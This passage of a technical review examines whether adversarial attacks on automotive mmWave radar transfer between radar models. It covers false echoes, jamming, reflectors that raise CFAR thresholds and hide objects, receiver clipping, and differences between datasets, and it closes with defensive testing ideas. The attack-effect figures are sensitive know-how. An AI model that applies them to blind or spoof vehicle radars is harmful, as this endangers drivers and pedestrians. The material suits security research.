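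Radar attacks depend on similar conditions. For example, whether Ordean and Garcia's noise hid an object depended on the form of CFAR detection. To estimate how many cars are exposed, researchers would need to know each production radar's form of CFAR, chirp settings and filters. Drone users had shared their logs publicly, but for most production radars only the manufacturers have this information.

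## How chips, antennas and preprocessing affect transfer

Two radars on the same road can receive the same waves and still pass very different data to a detector. Researchers usually develop an attack on one radar, with one set of chirp settings and one processing chain, so its success on another radar depends on how much these differ. *Generative Adversarial Synthesis of Radar Point Cloud Scenes* (2024) states that radar products differ so much that it is extremely difficult to reuse one product's data in training for another.

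### Chirp bandwidth and timing

Chirps can differ even between radars built from similar parts. RaDelft and *Rad-R*, the dataset of radar hardware faults, both use Texas Instruments boards with 12 transmitters and 16 receivers. RaDelft's chirps rise by 35 MHz per microsecond and give a range resolution of 0.2 metres. Rad-R's chirps rise by 79 MHz per microsecond and give a finer resolution of 0.06 metres, but the radar's maximum range is only 15 metres.

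The effect of chirp slope depends on how an attacker makes a false echo. A repeater that only delays the radar's signal puts the false object at the same distance on both boards, because a delay corresponds to the same distance at any slope. If a device instead shifts the frequency of the returned signal by 1 MHz, the false object moves by 4.3 metres with RaDelft's chirps and by 1.9 metres with Rad-R's. An attacker who transmits chirps with the wrong slope creates no distinct false object, because mixing produces a sweeping tone that spreads over many distance cells. This raises the noise level and may hide a weak object, so a failed spoofing attack can still work as jamming.

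Carrier frequency affects a radar's speed axis but not its distance axis, as Mueller, Zanca and colleagues (2026) show for 60 and 77 GHz radars in *A Universal Raw-IQ Radar Encoder for Cross-Sensor Human Sensing*. The angle axis across the receivers is also unaffected, provided that each radar spaces its receivers half its own wavelength apart. The same movement shifts the phase 28% further at 77 GHz than at 60 GHz. With equal chirp timing, an attack pattern that extends along the speed axis and was made for one radar would therefore have the wrong width on the other.

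### One car in two sets of data

*ERASE-Net* compares CARRADA with data that the chip maker NXP simulated in MATLAB to represent a typical FMCW radar. The simulated radar sweeps 159 MHz, which gives a range resolution of 0.95 metres, whereas CARRADA's cells are 0.20 metres deep. The table shows the same objects under both sets of parameters.

| | CARRADA | NXP simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of a distance cell | 0.20 m | 0.95 m |
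| Car 4.5 m long | about 22 cells | about 5 cells |
| Pattern 0.3 m deep | 1.5 cells | 0.3 cells |
| Digital pattern 2 cells deep | 0.4 m | 1.9 m |
| 16 neighbouring cells used by CFAR | 3.2 m | 15.2 m |
| Object approaching at 18 m/s | appears to recede at 8.9 m/s | appears to approach at 18 m/s |

If a car's echo comes evenly from its whole length, an attack that removes the echo from a strip 0.3 metres deep can empty one cell in CARRADA and halve the power of the next. In the NXP data, the same strip covers about a third of one cell, which loses 32% of its power, or less than 2 decibels. Shifting one part of the car's surface by a millimetre can change the power by far more than that, so a detector that works on the NXP data probably tolerates the loss.

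A strong added reflector of the same depth dominates one of the car's five cells in the NXP data, but only about two of the 22 in CARRADA. Coarse cells therefore let a strong added echo change a larger share of the car, although they weaken an attack that removes a little of the echo. Two reflectors 0.3 metres apart land in different CARRADA cells but usually in the same NXP cell, where their echoes can reinforce or cancel each other.

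A digital pattern is sized in cells rather than metres, so copying it from one dataset to the other without rescaling makes it almost five times as deep.

Real cars reflect unevenly, and the peak from a single reflector spreads into neighbouring cells, so real changes would be less tidy. The NXP figures also leave some doubt about the depth of each cell. The simulated tensor has 424 distance cells, twice the number of samples in each chirp, probably because of zero-padding. If those cells cover the full 200 metres, each is 0.47 metres deep and the car spans nine or ten of them, though the resolution would still be 0.95 metres.

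### Transmitters and virtual arrays

Rad-R's 12 transmitters take turns so that the radar can tell their echoes apart. Each one sends only every twelfth chirp, which cuts the highest unambiguous speed to a twelfth. In the first section's example, the limit would fall from 25 metres per second to about 2. A false object with a believable speed on one radar could therefore have an implausible speed on another.

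RADIal's transmitters send at the same time, each with a different phase code. Alsharif and colleagues explain that each object therefore appears several times along the speed axis of the radar maps, and that networks reading these maps are trained with the repeats present. A pattern designed for CARRADA's maps has no such repeats, so it would look unlike any object in RADIal's training data.

Multiplexing can also distort the apparent direction of a false echo. A real echo's phase depends on which transmitter sent the signal and which receiver picked it up. A repeater preserves this relation because it returns the signals from all the radar's transmitters. A separate roadside transmitter sends all its signals from one place, so unless it is straight ahead, their phases don't match those of an echo from a single direction. It could create a clean false object on a radar with one transmitter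 but a blurred or misplaced one on a radar with 12 transmitters.

The width of the virtual array determines whether the radar can separate an attacker from the target. A transmitter 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to one side is 5.7 degrees off the centre line. A radar with CARRADA's resolution of about 14 degrees would merge its signal with that of a car straight ahead at the same apparent distance and speed, while one with RaDelft's 1.33 degrees would show two objects. Software could also use height to flag an echo from a drone or a bridge as suspect. According to *DRaGAN* (2026), the nuScenes points have no height, but those of newer datasets such as View-of-Delft and TruckScenes do.

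*ERASE-Net*'s parameter table is misleading about angle. Its value of 0.70 degrees for CARRADA is the width of a zero-padded cell, while its 2.01 degrees for the NXP radar appears to be a true resolution, which would take about 57 virtual antennas at half-wavelength spacing. If so, the NXP radar's angular resolution is about seven times finer than that of CARRADA's radar, not about three times coarser as the table suggests.

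### Receiver noise and saturation

Receiver noise sets the weakest echo a radar can detect. A noisier receiver hides faint false echoes, but it also has less margin when an attacker weakens a real one. An object that cuts a car's echo by 10 decibels reduces a noise-limited radar's detection range for that car to 56% of the original. A range of 200 metres falls to 112 metres, which is still enough to stop from motorway speed, and a range of 60 metres falls to 34 metres.

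A strong signal can also overload the receiver, causing the amplifier or converter to clip the wave. Clipping creates extra frequencies, which spread false energy across the map. A radar that can handle higher power would show the same signal as a single strong echo. An attack meant to add one false object may therefore hide many real ones when the receiver clips, although clipping also makes the interference easier to notice.

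Even two units of the same model differ slightly in the strength and phase of each receiver channel. Rad-R shows how readily networks learn such details. It contains recordings from a radar in normal condition and with four kinds of fault, including a partly covered front and copper foil over some of the receiving antennas. Networks identified the kind of fault in later frames from the same recordings with a macro-F1 (an average over the classes, where 1 is perfect) above 0.98.

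When the team trained on one severity of each fault and tested on the other, one network scored only 0.49. Its input included the absolute phase of every channel, which hardly changes within a recording. A version that used standardised signal strength and the phase change between chirps reached 0.66, and the best network for ordinary range-Doppler maps reached 0.63. In a related test, standardising the signal strength produced most of the improvement.

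An attack optimised on recordings from one radar could rely on details specific to that unit and fail on another unit of the same model. Rad-R cannot show how likely this is because all its data come from one device on one day.

### Fourier settings and scaling

Before the Fourier transform, most radar software multiplies the samples by a window, a curve that fades out at both ends. Without a window, a strong echo produces side peaks, and the nearest are the largest, about 13 decibels weaker than the main peak. A Hann window, a common choice, lowers the largest side peaks to about 31 decibels below the main peak, but makes the main peak wider. If a false echo is 20 decibels stronger than the echo of a nearby pedestrian, its nearest side peaks are about 7 decibels stronger than the pedestrian's echo without a window and could hide it, but about 11 decibels weaker with a Hann window.

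Scaling can spread the effect of an attack over the whole map. Rad-R's software converts each map to decibels and then rescales it so that the weakest cell becomes 0 and the strongest 1. In a map that runs from 0 to 40 decibels, a pedestrian at 20 decibels becomes 0.5 and a car at 40 becomes 1. If an attacker adds an 80-decibel echo anywhere in the map, the car drops to 0.5 and the pedestrian to 0.25, although their own echoes haven't changed. With a fixed scale, both would keep their values. The same signal could therefore disturb a network's whole input or only a single spot, depending on how the map is scaled.

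In *Comprehensive Deployment-Oriented Assessment for Cross-Environment Generalization in Deep Learning-Based mmWave Radar Sensing*, Tanaka, Ikeda and Yonemoto (2025) trained a network to count people in a room and then rearranged the furniture. Scaling down cells whose strength barely changed over time roughly halved the counting error. The test was indoors and used the same radar throughout, so it is only indirect evidence for cars. A moving car also cannot use the method in this form, because its surroundings never stay still in the radar's view.

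### CFAR, interference removal and tracking

CFAR passes on only the cells above its threshold. It is therefore likely to remove small changes spread over many cells, but a change that pushes one cell just over the threshold can have its full effect.

In *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar*, Huang, Prabhakara and colleagues (2025) measured how much information preprocessing steps remove. They trained networks on up to 24 hours of data from a handheld and bicycle-mounted radar to reconstruct the occupied space around it. Dropping the phase after the Fourier transforms made no significant difference. Reducing the antenna data to estimated angles raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 28%. CFAR raised it by 31.5%, according to Mueller and colleagues, who cite the study. The data CFAR discards can therefore improve a network's reconstruction, but an attacker cannot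 exploit that data if the network never receives it.

The physical size of the CFAR neighbourhood also affects transfer. Eight cells on each side span 1.6 metres in CARRADA and 7.6 metres in the NXP data, not counting the nearest cells, which CFAR leaves out. A strong echo 5 metres behind a car could therefore raise the car's threshold in the NXP data but not in CARRADA. In CARRADA, the neighbours of a cell in the middle of a car lie mostly on the car, so the car's own echoes raise its threshold.

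Interference removal affects jamming and spoofing differently. Another radar's chirps usually appear in the beat signal as a tone that sweeps quickly through many frequencies, while a real object gives a steady tone. Ristea, Anghel and Ionescu (2020), in *Estimating the Magnitude and Phase of Automotive Radar Signals*, trained a network to remove sweeping tones and keep the steady ones. A well-synchronised false echo is also a steady tone, so the network would probably keep it.

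A common alternative is zeroing, which deletes the affected samples. Ristea and colleagues found that this works poorly when the interference covers much of the chirp, because the deleted samples also contain the real echoes. An attacker might therefore hide an object by causing the radar to delete the samples that contain the object's echoes.

Tracking adds a requirement that depends on the frame rate. If a tracker accepts an object after detecting it in three of five frames, a false point that appears in a random 20% of frames meets this condition in only 6% of five-frame periods, while one that appears in 90% of frames meets it in 99%. A 0.15-second burst of interference covers at most two frames of the nuScenes radars, which run at 13 frames per second, but at least four frames at CRUW's 30 frames per second. Tracking can also prolong an attack, since many trackers keep a confirmed object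 for a while after its detections stop.

### Networks moved to another radar

The clearest automotive evidence comes from Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*. They trained three camera-radar detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, using View-of-Delft and TJ4DRadSet. Both datasets provide points from a single front-facing radar. The table gives each detector's mean average precision in percent, alongside the score of the same detector trained on the test dataset.

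| Detector | TJ4DRadSet: trained on View-of-Delft | TJ4DRadSet: trained on it | View-of-Delft: trained on TJ4DRadSet | View-of-Delft: trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 22.0 | 35.5 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| RaCFormer | 25.1 | 40.3 | 32.7 | 54.4 |
| RCBEVDet | 22.7 | 37.4 | 31.6 | 50.0 |

Each detector lost between 35% and 40% of the score it could have reached. The radar is only one possible cause, because the camera, the roads and the traffic also changed. Qiu and colleagues developed a training method that varies the camera images but not the radar points. The method recovered between a quarter and two fifths of the loss, so the camera probably accounts for a good part of it.

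*CLRNet* (2026) reports a much larger drop in performance in a different task, working out where a radar sits relative to a camera. The network's median error on the Dual-Radar dataset was 1.8 centimetres when it was trained on that dataset, but 139 centimetres when it was trained on View-of-Delft. The network may simply have learned where the sensors sit on the training car, in which case the result is weak evidence about radar signals.

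Transfer is easier when the hardware matches. *RadarOSV* (2026) describes two datasets, RaDelft and BRIDGE-Liv, recorded with the same radar model and similar settings and processed with the same pipeline. A network trained on BRIDGE-Liv reached an overlap score of 25.4% after one pass through RaDelft's training data, while a new network reached 25.0% after five. The gain was mostly in training time, but it shows that what the network had learned from BRIDGE-Liv was useful on RaDelft.

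Ristea and colleagues' interference network is the best example of transfer from simulation to more than one real radar. They trained it on 96,000 synthetic signals with a single set of chirp settings, then applied it without adjustment to recordings from two real radars, one of them an NXP TEF810X mounted on the bumper of a car on a two-lane road. In nine example plots, it left less noise than zeroing did. The study gives no score for the real recordings, which contain no clean signal to compare with, so the claim that the network suits a wide range of radars rests on a few plots.

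### Indirect evidence from indoor and human sensing

Mueller and colleagues tested a change of radar under more controlled conditions, though not for driving. They trained an encoder, a network that compresses radar data into a short list of numbers, on raw signals from four Texas Instruments boards with between 4 and 12 virtual antennas. To make the data compatible, they padded all recordings to a common grid and standardised the signal strength. They then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its output to recognise activities, gestures, sign language or ways of walking.

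Leaving the test radar out of the encoder's training lowered accuracy by at most 5.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell more when the people tested were not in the classifier's training data. On the walking benchmark, it dropped from 90.0% with the same people to 69.3% with new ones, with the test radar left out of the encoder's training in both cases. Mueller and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work by Gurbuz and colleagues, in which performance fell by about 70% when the radars differed.

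The classifier still learned from labelled recordings made with the test radar, so the small loss does not mean that a finished network can be used on a new radar unchanged. The recordings also show one person at short range. The closest parallel for attacks is an attacker who starts with general knowledge of several radars and then tunes the attack on a copy of the target radar.

In *DREAM-PCD*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a change of radar settings separately from a change of dataset. Their network cleans up radar point clouds, mostly indoors. They scored it by Chamfer distance, which measures how far the cleaned points lie from lidar points, so lower is better. The network scored 0.27 on the indoor test set, 0.39 with a different frequency band and a sampling rate of 10 MHz instead of 11, and 10.52 on ColoRadar, another team's dataset.

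Most of that last increase may come from the data rather than the network. A conventional method that needs no training data scored 11.39 on ColoRadar, against 5.12 on the indoor test set. Geng and colleagues also had to switch off part of their system for ColoRadar, but switching it off indoors made little difference. RPDNet, a rival learned method, did far worse, with its score rising from 0.63 on the indoor test set to 94.33 on ColoRadar. Two networks with similar indoor scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they transfer.

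A detector's poor performance on a new radar is evidence that the two radars' data differ in ways that affect neural networks. An attack tuned to fine details of the original radar's data would probably fail on the new radar too. But a car maker would not deploy a detector trained for the wrong radar, and none of these experiments tested the more relevant case, where the same attack is used against a second radar with its own properly trained detector.

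### An attack that depended on the radar's settings

*Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection* (Akinwale, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that settings can determine whether an attack works. Its attack, mmVeil, targets security systems that detect intruders. Moving reflectors attached to the intruder raise the CFAR threshold around the intruder and around each other, so that ideally neither the intruder nor the reflectors are detected.

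Without the reflectors, the radar detected a slow robot in every frame of an outdoor test. With them, the radar missed both the robot and the reflectors in 44% of frames, averaged over ten runs. The miss rate was 34% in a corridor and 15% for a walking person outdoors. Small changes in the robot's speed had little effect on the miss rate.

Akinwale and colleagues then tried 15 combinations of range and speed resolution on the same radar model. The share of frames without a detection ranged from 0 to 46% and exceeded 30% in only four combinations. For some settings, they found no arrangement of reflectors that worked, so failure to transfer between settings doesn't fully explain the zeros. They could not find a precise rule to predict the result and recommend testing each configuration before using it.

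The attack's success also depended on the form of CFAR. Two variants that use fewer neighbouring cells made the attack slightly more effective, while one that uses the median of the neighbours almost eliminated it, because the reflectors could change only a few of those cells. Ordean and Garcia's noise attack also failed to hide a reflector from a ranked form of CFAR. The two attacks raise the threshold in different ways, and ranking worked against both, which suggests that it resists this kind of attack in general. Akinwale and colleagues caution that more reflectors might still overcome it.

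Even in the outdoor test, the attack left the robot or a reflector visible in more than half of the frames. The radar recorded roughly 670 frames in the 17 seconds or so that the robot took to cover the 5 metres, so an alarm or tracker that needs only a few detections would probably have noticed it. The distances and speeds were also far below those of road traffic. The sensitivity to settings carries over to cars, because car radars use the same kinds of CFAR and involve the same choices of resolution. The study used one radar model, so it does not show how much the chip or antenna layout would add.

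### What a production radar passes on

Alsharif and colleagues, whose team includes a researcher at NXP, state that radars typically use dedicated accelerators to compute much of the point cloud, including the angles, to reduce the main computer's workload. Most high-resolution radars then output only the points.

This makes an attack on the radar's internal map harder to evaluate, because an outsider can see only whether the final points changed.

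The description covers the radar's output but not how the rest of the car uses it. A learned detector could run in the main computer on the points the radar sends, or inside the radar on richer data, and some cars may not have one. The description also comes from a research paper rather than manufacturers' specifications, and it doesn't give the share of cars on the road that it applies to.

Many vehicles also carry more than one radar. *DRaGAN* describes placing sensors around the vehicle as normal and uses a dataset recorded with six radars on a truck. Where two radars' fields of view overlap, they measure a false object from different positions, and their measurements may conflict. A front radar with a long, narrow field of view may be the only one that covers distant objects.

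### Whether variety protects cars

This evidence may mean that variety among radar systems makes large-scale attacks difficult. Bandwidth, multiplexing, scaling and CFAR can each change the effect of the same signal, and a car maker can combine them in many ways. mmVeil's success fell to zero when only the settings changed on the same radar model. The attacker also has to deal with different networks. In the TileMask study, objects designed for one network worked less well on three others that used the same kind of radar data.

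Shared hardware, on the other hand, may help attacks transfer. RADDet, CARRADA and CRUW all come from the same Texas Instruments prototype, and Geng's and Huang's teams used the same AWR1843 chip as the TileMask experiments. Research hardware is probably less varied than the radars in cars, but a manufacturer may fit one radar with the same firmware to a whole model range. An attacker who buys that radar can test an attack on it before trying it on other cars with the same unit. Differences between brands do not protect a car whose radar is known to be vulnerable.

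Physics also limits how much radars differ. A metal surface that reflects the signal away from the radar does so regardless of the chirp or the network, and every FMCW radar converts delay into distance. Attacks that exploit these effects should transfer more easily than a pattern tuned to one network, though the radar's resolution and noise still determine how much they matter. Mueller and colleagues' results suggest that boards differ partly by a fixed scaling along each axis, which an attacker who knows the scaling could correct for.

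Alsharif and colleagues propose enriched point clouds as a standard input for future radar networks, and Huang and colleagues want large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Either approach would let manufacturers train on far more data, which should improve ordinary performance. But if many manufacturers adapted the same published model, an attacker could study it once and look for weaknesses that remain after adaptation.

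A team could test the two readings against each other with existing equipment. It could build an attack on one radar, run it unchanged on a second radar with its own trained detector, then tune it for the second radar and run it again. If only the tuned version works, differences between radars make the attack more work but don't prevent it. If neither version works, the second radar has some protection, at least against that attack. If the team recorded raw samples on both radars, it could later change the window, scaling and CFAR to find out which of them made the difference.
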